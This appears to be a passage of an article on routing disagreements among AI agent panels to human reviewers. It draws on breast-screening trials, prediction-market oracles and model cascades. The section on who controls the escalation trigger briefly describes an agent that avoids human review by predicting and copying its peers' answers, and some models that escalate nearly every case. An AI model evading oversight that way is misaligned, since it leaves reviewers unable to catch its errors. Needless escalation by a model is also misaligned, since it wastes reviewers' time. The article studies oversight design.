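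The reviewer can lose this advantage by following the panel. Bondi and colleagues compared four conditions: no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4 to 61.9 percent, perhaps because people looked more carefully. On images the model had got wrong, showing only the prediction lowered accuracy to 41.9 percent, compared with 50.6 percent under the other three conditions. On images the model had got right, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. This gain was smaller because people already agreed with the model on most of those images.

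Bondi and colleagues doubt that these exact effects would hold for other tasks. Hiding the agents' work from the reviewer can also waste useful evidence, such as a report of a strike at the port that two agents found. It makes sense for the reviewer to judge the case first and then read the strongest reasons on each side. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers first judge independently, then give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI.

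Withholding the AI's answer can change the type of errors people make as well as the number. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding a model's least reliable predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from following bad advice but led them to miss more conditions (false negatives). If a missed condition does more harm than a false alarm, the team has to give the two errors separate values of L.

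### There has to be time for the review

Each review delays the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues model this as a queue and add the cost of waiting to the cost of review. The best threshold for accepting an answer without review then falls as the queue grows, so the system accepts some answers that it would have escalated if the queue were shorter. This minimises total cost in their model, which assumes that the expert is always right. It also means two patients with identical scans can get different treatment because one arrived later. A hospital might prefer to add reviewers, or reserve some of their time for the most serious cases.

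Reviewers also get tired, but existing methods treat human accuracy as constant, as *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was 50. In its simulations, human accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with each case the system sends. In one version, accuracy starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and falls towards 70.

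Fatigue can make a reviewer less accurate than the panel partway through the day. Suppose the panel in the worked example errs on 30 of every 100 split cases, while the reviewer errs on 20 of the first 100 and 36 of the next 100. Reviewing all 200 gives an error rate of 28 percent and prevents four errors, but reviewing only the first 100 would prevent ten. These numbers are invented, and Zhang and colleagues' fatigue curves are assumptions too, so a team would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy over a shift.

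Panel size also affects the reviewers' workload. A large panel of accurate, independent agents can split on most questions even though its majority is almost never wrong. Escalating every split from such a panel would give reviewers many cases to check, almost all of which the majority had already answered correctly.

### Unanimous errors need another check

A system that escalates only split votes would never send a person the 29 pairs that Kohli's models all gave the same wrong label. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues more generally that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent those reviewers are.

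The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of the unanimous cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for cases that an automated judge did not flag, and says the human auditors should not know the judge's verdict. Random checks are more useful for estimating how many errors the unanimous cases contain than for correcting them. Checking 5 percent of the 800 unanimous cases takes 40 reviews and finds 1.6 errors on average. About one such sample in five contains no errors, so the team has to combine results from many batches.

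A perfect reviewer who checked every unanimous case would remove all 32 errors, at 25 reviews per error. If the reviewer errs on 2 percent of the cases, removing each error takes 50 reviews. This could be worthwhile for a system that approves cancer treatment, but a content moderator would probably spend the time better elsewhere.

Without random checks, a system that learns from its reviewers can also stay overconfident, because it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. Suppose unanimous answers are right 68 percent of the time, as with the smaller model on MedMCQA. The chance that the first five an expert reviews are all right is about one in seven. A system that concluded from those five that unanimous answers are always right would accept every later one without review and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy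 until enough reviews are in.

Some shared errors can be detected without a human. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives two models both a claim and its opposite, such as "the delivery arrived by Friday" and "the delivery did not arrive by Friday". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses shared errors when both models are consistent, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. The paper also sets limits on how often two models can be wrong together. If one errs on 10 percent of claims and the other on 20 percent, both are wrong on at most 10 percent, and on at least 2 percent unless they tend to err on different claims.

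### The agents should not control the trigger

If any dissent sends a case to a human, a single agent can trigger a review of any case. Suppose a faulty agent starts to dissent at random on a tenth of the 800 cases that would have been unanimous. The reviewers then get 80 more cases, containing about three errors. If they err on 5 percent of these cases, they leave about four errors instead of three. Requiring two dissenters would prevent this, but then a lone agent that noticed a real problem couldn't trigger a review.

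An agent can also prevent human review by giving the answer it expects the others to give. Collecting the answers separately makes this harder, though copies of one model may still predict each other's answers well.

Letting a model decide whether to escalate a case to a human is unreliable, even without bad intent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on hotel bookings, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model read a case and a statement of how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as that lenders approved 91 percent of similar applicants. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

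This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 percent, so according to the fitted line they would escalate most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Newer models may behave differently, but replacing one model with another could sharply change reviewers' workload without changing accuracy.

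Instructions helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as a review, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0 percent of the time. Telling the model the costs raised this rate to 63.9 percent, and letting it reason at length made almost no difference (61.9 percent), but doing both raised the rate to 78.8 percent. Fine-tuning the model on worked examples of the cost calculation raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, including on a task left out of the training.

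That last result is limited because the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When the prompt omitted it, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent. Its choices were then right about 84 percent of the time overall, but only 48 to 68 percent of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio. A panel's record on past splits could supply this figure.

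In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a separate layer decides when to ask for help, instead of the agent. It scores each case and asks for help when the score passes a threshold, and also on a random share of the remaining cases. The agent can't switch off these random requests, and the layer uses their results to correct the threshold over time. In tests with three models on four tasks, the best versions asked for help less often than models that decided for themselves when to ask, while missing no more of the cases where help would have mattered.

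### Choosing cases by what a review would add

Kiyani and colleagues' score estimates the chance that help will improve the agent's answer, and that chance can be low even when the agent is very unsure. For questions with a right answer, they count help as valuable only when it corrects a wrong answer, so help that makes a right answer wrong counts the same as help that changes nothing. This matters little when the help is a database query, but human reviewers make mistakes, so the score for human review should subtract the chance that the reviewer will make a right answer wrong.

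*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach directly with selection by disagreement. It examines which parts of a case a human should judge, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A selection rule then picked a few aspects for a human to judge, and a statistical model combined the human and language-model judgments to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

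Their rule ranks each aspect by

value = (weight of the human's judgment in the outcome)² × (variance in that judgment that the AI's scores can't predict)

The second term differs from the size of the disagreement. Suppose the AI rates three papers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 for clarity, and humans rate them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Subtracting 0.3 from the AI's ratings removes this large gap, so a human adds nothing. For originality, the AI rates all three papers 0.6, and humans rate them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average gap is under 0.1, but only the human ratings distinguish the papers. Choosing the criterion with the largest disagreement would send clarity to a human, while Tan and colleagues' rule would send originality if originality affects the outcome.

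With two aspects sent to humans, the disagreement rule's predictions missed the reviewers' average score by 0.08 to 0.14 points more than the value rule's. That difference is large, because replacing one model's scores with human judgments on all ten aspects lowered the average miss only from about 0.70 points to just under 0.50. With three aspects sent to humans, the value rule's average miss was within 0.013 points of the miss with full human judgments.

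This study measured disagreement as the predicted gap between one AI and a human, not the gap between agents that splits a panel. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, and those same reviews supplied the score to predict, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The value rule chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed list would have done as well. The reasoning still applies to panels. If one agent always gives higher probabilities than the others, its dissent is predictable and a correction can deal with it, whereas a human is more useful where past human review improved the answer.

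### When the question is about values

The escalation rule depends on an error rate, which some questions don't have. If five agents disagree about whether to drop a supplier that sent its drivers home in a heatwave, no later event will show which of them was right. A human should then be involved because somebody has to answer for the decision, and the people it affects need someone they can object to. The buyer's manager may reason less carefully than the agents and still be the right person to decide, because the company made the manager responsible for such decisions.

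*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime it examines relies on. One example is the right to human intervention in some decisions under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law.

Value questions should therefore go to a human even when the agents are unanimous, because agents trained on similar text may agree on a judgment that the people affected would reject. Tan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their data. Their rule never selected ethics for human judgment, because fewer than 4 percent of the reviews mentioned it and the scores hardly varied. They recommend that the responsible body name the aspects that humans must always judge. Doing this for ethics required one extra human judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

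Language models may be able to detect some of these questions themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models escalated 68 to 100 percent of them. Several of these models escalate almost everything, so their high rates are weak evidence. Qwen3.5-9B is more informative because it was more selective on ordinary tasks, where it escalated about half the time when the stated accuracy was 56 percent and less often when it was higher. It escalated 68 percent of the dilemmas, even though its predictions matched people's choices 61 percent of the time.

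A contractor who moderates comments for an hourly wage has no better claim than the agents to decide what a community may say, and a manager who approves whatever the majority recommends isn't exercising any judgment. Reviewers can also be biased. Madras and colleagues show that a system can reduce the harm by deferring to a reviewer less often on cases involving groups that reviewer treats unfairly. This is reasonable for factual predictions, but on questions of value it would let the system's designers decide whose judgment counts. A community could instead settle the principle in advance, let the agents apply it to ordinary cases, and keep human review for appeals and cases the principle doesn't cover.

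## What happened where systems escalated on disagreement

The best evidence on escalation with real reviewers comes from breast screening. In many countries, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether the woman should come back for further tests. If they disagree, colleagues settle the case in a step called arbitration or a consensus conference. Some programmes have tried AI as one of the readers, and they send its disagreements with the radiologists through the same step.

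These disagreements were between a human and an AI, not among a panel of AIs. A radiologist and a mammography system may share fewer errors than two language models do. If so, disagreement between them is a better warning of error. The results still matter for panels because they show what human reviewers do when they have to decide whether a dissenting AI is right.

### When AI replaces the second reader

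In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres to test replacing the second reader with an AI system from Google. Working in pairs, 22 specialists arbitrated every case that needed it, both for the original two human readers and for one human reader and the AI. The specialists' decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

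The records covered 39 months, so they also included cancers found between screenings (interval cancers) or at the next screening three years later. In all, 723 women had cancer.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 (7.6%) | 5,283 (11.6%) |
| Women with cancer flagged by at least one reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Women with cancer recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
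| Women without cancer cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The detection rates look low because they include cancers that emerged up to three years later, some of which may not have been visible at the time. Before arbitration, the pairing with AI had flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the two human readers had. Arbitration reduced this lead to about nine, a difference that could be due to chance.

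The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. Of these, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. The researchers could compare the AI's markings with the cancer's true location in 84 cases. The AI had marked only the right place in 24 of them, and both right and wrong places in 20. In four women with several cancers, it had found one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to believe it.

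The arbitrators also correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's flags on women without cancer, about 25 for each of the 93 cancers they dismissed. Accepting more of the AI's flags to catch some of those cancers would also have meant recalling some of the 2,307 women for tests they didn't need.

Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the dismissals. They were available for 75.3 percent of the dismissed cancers but only 50.5 percent of all the cases arbitrated in the AI pairing. The AI doesn't look at earlier images, and Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators saw no change since the last screening or discounted the AI because it couldn't make the comparison. It is normally useful to ask a human who has information the AI lacks, but here that information may have led some reviewers to dismiss a correct warning. The study can't confirm this because nobody arbitrated the same cases without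 the earlier images.

Replacing a reader with the AI reduced the number of first and second readings by humans by 46 percent, after allowing for mammograms that the AI couldn't process. The researchers estimated that total reading time fell by 40 percent, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but their own counts give about 34 percent on that assumption. But arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22 percent at the one that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

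*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same AI system on 115,973 women and reached a more optimistic result. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised cancer detection by about 18 percent, cut reading time by 32 percent and increased arbitrations by 60 percent. But the simulation compared the readers' flags before arbitration. With real arbitrators, the detection rate in Warren and colleagues' study rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women. A team that estimates the benefit of escalation from its agents' answers alone could overestimate it in the same way.

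### When AI is an additional reader

Other programmes kept both human readers and used AI to pick out cases that the readers had passed as normal. This could increase the number of cancers detected without losing any that a replaced reader might have found. The table covers cases that only the AI flagged. The figures for the German centre are its results with AI minus its results without AI.

| Study | Cases reviewed because of AI alone | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 reviews |
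|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm trial | 1,886 (3.4% of women) | 86 | 19 | 1.0 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 (12.4%) | 55 | 11 | 0.8 |
| One German screening unit | 861 (5.6%) | 149 | 10 | 1.2 |
| German nationwide study | 2,233 (0.9% of examinations) | 541 | 204 | 9.1 |

The Stockholm figures come from *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues. Two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from 54,991 women, and every case that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. After discussion, 14.2 percent of the women flagged by a single radiologist were recalled, but only 4.6 percent of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4 percent of those flagged by a single radiologist had cancer, compared with 22 percent of those flagged by the AI alone.

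This could mean that the radiologists were too ready to dismiss the AI, or that they recalled only its most convincing cases, which would include more cancers. Cases with two flags give a clearer comparison. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 57.2 percent of the women flagged by two radiologists and 38.6 percent of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. They found nine cancers among the 629 women in the first group and 61 among the 632 in the second. The gap would close only if about 52 of the 269 women dismissed from the first group had undetected cancer, which is hard to believe. The radiologists apparently gave too much weight to a colleague's agreement compared with the AI's.

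*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes screening in Aberdeen, where the AI's opinion was released only after the usual process had decided against recall. If the AI disagreed, two or three specialists looked again. They found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had caught, an increase of 10.4 percent. Human arbitrators had already considered and cleared four of the 11.

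Most of the additional reviews were quick, with 63 percent taking 30 seconds or less, but they increased the reading workload by 6 percent and recalls by 11.3 percent. De Vries and colleagues also report that the system could save up to 31 percent of the workload, based on a simulation in which the AI also replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader agree that a mammogram is normal.

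*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 15,356 women in Germany. Adding the AI raised the number of cases in the consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838 and cancers detected from 105 to 115. Each additional cancer therefore took about 86 more conference cases and 15 more recalls. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a lower-risk subtype. The AI also missed 13 cancers that a radiologist caught, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type, so the radiologists' dissent was needed too.

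The nationwide German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), had a much higher yield. Its AI alerted radiologists when they had passed a mammogram that it rated as highly suspicious. They saw 2,233 alerts among 260,739 examinations and accepted 1,077. The alerts appeared on fewer than 1 percent of examinations, and alerts limited to the most suspicious cases are more likely to be right and easier to take seriously. Sending the alert directly to the radiologist who had read the mammogram might also have helped. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the AI systems differed too.

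The opposite disagreement was far less productive. Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to the consensus conference although the AI had tagged them as normal, and these yielded 20 cancers. Ignoring such cases would have saved many reviews but missed those 20 cancers.

The four cancer counts leave out any cancers among women whom reviewers decided not to recall. Lehnen and colleagues counted all of these women as cancer-free. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have three years of follow-up, and according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the Stockholm researchers planned to check for interval cancers later. The number left out could be substantial. In Warren and colleagues' study, 3.9 percent of the roughly 2,400 AI flags that arbitrators dismissed were on women with cancer. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,290 women not recalled in Aberdeen would have cancer,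 though this is a very rough guide because the AI system and setting were different.

A Swedish randomised trial called MASAI did measure interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The result supports using AI in screening, but the trial didn't test arbitration. Its AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

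### Three models that settle prediction markets

In the Yale thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) used disagreement among three language models as the signal to escalate. People on prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone has to rule on whether it did. Kota gave the models the same search results for 1,189 past questions from the market Kalshi and asked each for a yes or no and a confidence score. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the thesis calls GPT-5 nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables.

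The majority answer was right on 82.9 percent of the questions, hardly better than the best single model (82.4 percent). Agreement was much more useful for finding doubtful answers than for improving accuracy. The error counts in this table follow from the published accuracies.

| Panel result | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, average confidence above the median | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
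| Unanimous, average confidence below the median | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split 2 to 1 | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

Escalating only the questions on which the three models disagreed would send 18 percent of all questions to a human. A perfect reviewer would reduce the errors from 203 to 114 and raise accuracy to 90.4 percent. A reviewer who got a fifth of the escalated questions wrong would leave about 156 errors. More than half of the panel's errors would never reach the reviewer, because all three models had given the same wrong answer.

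Kota therefore proposes also escalating unanimous answers with low confidence. This would leave 12 errors among the automatic answers, but humans would have to rule on 53 percent of the questions. By comparison, in UMA, an existing system that settles disputes by human vote, users challenge about 1.5 percent of proposed outcomes, and a vote takes two to four days.

No human reviewed any of the questions. Kota worked out afterwards which questions the escalation rules would have selected, and treated Kalshi's rulings as the right answers. The thesis therefore shows that splits predict errors, but it doesn't show how many of those errors a reviewer would correct or how many new ones they would make.

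One of the unanimous errors shows that a reviewer would need to be able to run new searches. The question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned him, and all three models answered no. A reviewer who read only those results would probably have made the same mistake, but another search would have turned up the answer in a minute.

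Kota also tested a version in which the models read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. The models initially disagreed on 187 questions. After the discussion, they agreed on 58 of these and were right on 56.9 percent of the 58, hardly more than the 52.7 percent on the questions where they still disagreed. A system that checked for disagreement only after the discussion would have accepted those 58 answers without review.

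Accuracy in the discussion version was only 76.1 percent. Some difference between the two runs other than the discussion, perhaps in the prompts, probably caused most of the drop, because most of the gap existed before the models had read anything from each other. When all three agreed in the opening round, they were right 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent in the version without discussion. The thesis's own counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of right answers. The models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two out of 3,567.

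### Judges and cascades that escalate on low confidence

Some systems escalate when a single model's confidence is low instead of when several models disagree. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2025) applies this to language models that judge which of two answers is better. If a judge's confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger judge. Kota cites recent work on cascades of this kind that guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human judgments.

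A guarantee of this kind covers only the comparisons that the system accepts, and setting the threshold requires human judgments of similar comparisons. The target is agreement with people, who can be wrong. If the people who supplied the judgments preferred longer answers regardless of quality, a judge with the same preference would easily meet the target.

Fanconi and van der Schaar's *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes such a chain with a human expert at the top. A small model answers first, and a larger one answers if the first answer's estimated chance of being correct is too low. If that estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to the expert. The main experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. To estimate the chance that an answer is correct, the system asks a model whether it is, compares the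 probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", and adjusts the result using 100 questions with known answers.

The system handled 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, adjusting its thresholds as it went. Fanconi and van der Schaar scored it on a combination of errors, computing cost and use of the expert. It did better than either model alone on two sets of school science questions and on the medical set MedMCQA. It had no clear advantage on MedQA, which uses questions from American medical licensing exams.

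The trouble on MedQA probably began with the choice of which questions to escalate to the expert. With the confidence method used in this test, passing questions from the small model to the large one gave 118 percent more accuracy per unit of computing cost than the baseline on the easier science set and 38 percent more on the harder one. The gain on MedQA was 5.6 percent, and MedMCQA showed a loss of 3.7 percent, both within the margin of error. The models' confidence scores apparently didn't show which of their medical answers were wrong, so the system had no good basis for choosing.

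The expert in these experiments was the dataset's answer key, so the results don't account for human error or fatigue. The combined score also doesn't show how often the system consulted the expert. The published formula for adjusting the thresholds counts an escalated question as one the system failed to answer correctly, then adds a penalty of 0.1. Escalating a question therefore carries a total penalty of 1.1, compared with 1 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the system was learning to avoid the expert. However, the paper's general definition of risk includes only the 0.1 penalty for escalation, so the printed formula may be a mistake.

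### Escalation to a stronger model

Escalation has clearer benefits when disagreements go to a larger model instead of a human. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) had several small models answer each question and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. If they were similar enough, the system returned the answer closest to the others. If not, it sent the question to Llama 3.1 70B.

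Limited to 40 percent of the computation the large model would use alone, the system scored 84.3 percent on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the models can read, compared with 82.7 percent for the large model. It matched the large model on French-to-English translation and came close on summaries of news articles. On TriviaQA, where models have to answer from memory, it scored only 75.0 percent against 80.7. This weaker result makes sense because small models that never learned a fact can't recover it by comparing answers, and may agree on a wrong guess. Soiffer and colleagues picked the best combination of small models for each task by its results, which may make the system look slightly better than it is.

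Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, apply the same rule as for escalation to humans: a case is worth passing on if the stronger model is sufficiently more likely to be right. They estimate the difference without any known answers:

score = P(strong model's answer differs from the weak one's) − P(two answers from the strong model differ)

Suppose the weak model dates an event to 1912. If the strong model dates it to 1914 in nine attempts out of ten and to 1912 in the other, the first term is 0.9 and the second is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The score is 0.72, so the question is worth escalating. If the strong model instead gives ten different years equally often, one of them 1912, both terms are 0.9. The score is then zero because the strong model is only guessing, even though the two models disagree as often as before.

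On three benchmarks, this score did better than a rule that used the weak model's exact probability of being right, as long as the system escalated no more than 40 percent of questions. Escalating a question that the weak model will get wrong doesn't help if the strong model will get it wrong too.

These gains may not carry over to human reviewers. A team can test a large model on thousands of questions with known answers to check whether it does better where the small models disagree, and can sample it repeatedly to see where it is guessing. Getting the same information about people would take several reviewers on each case, and their accuracy could change with their workload or their opinion of the AI. People may also do better than the comparison suggests if they have information that no model has seen.

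The formula also treats the strong model's usual answer as correct. If human reviewers replaced the strong model, the formula would fail on cases like the cancers that arbitrators dismissed in the study by Warren and colleagues. If most specialists would confidently reject a correct AI warning, both terms of the formula would make the case look ideal for escalation, and the specialists would then overrule the AI.

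### Where the benefit appeared and where it was lost

| Case | Who decided | Where the benefit appeared | Where it was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | Pairs of specialists | Less reading time | Arbitrators dismissed most of the additional cancers that the AI had flagged |
| AI as additional reader | Radiologists or a consensus group | About 10 percent more cancers in Aberdeen and the single German unit | More recalls, and an unknown number of cancers among dismissed cases |
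| Prediction markets | Nobody | Unanimous, confident answers were 97.9 percent accurate | More than half of the errors were unanimous |
| Three-tier system | An answer key in place of the expert | Three of four datasets | Poor confidence estimates on MedQA |
| Escalation to a stronger model | A 70-billion-parameter model | Similar quality at 40 percent of the computing cost on most tasks | Questions that depended on memory |

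Escalation corrects an error only if the case reaches a reviewer and the reviewer decides correctly. The share of errors corrected is the product of the rates at these two steps, so a low rate at either one can offset a high rate at the other. In Warren and colleagues' study, the human reader or the AI flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers that emerged after the original screening. Arbitration upheld the flag for about 31 of them. A more sensitive AI would send more of these cancers to arbitration, but arbitration might still dismiss three quarters of them. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, showing its confidence in each marked area and telling readers afterwards which of its warnings were right.

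The prediction-market system's known weakness is in choosing which answers to review. Escalating only the split questions would send 44 percent of its errors to a reviewer. Also escalating unanimous answers with low confidence would raise this to 94 percent, but would require three times as many reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a person would correct the answer. Kota could find this out by giving the 211 split questions to human arbitrators with a search engine.
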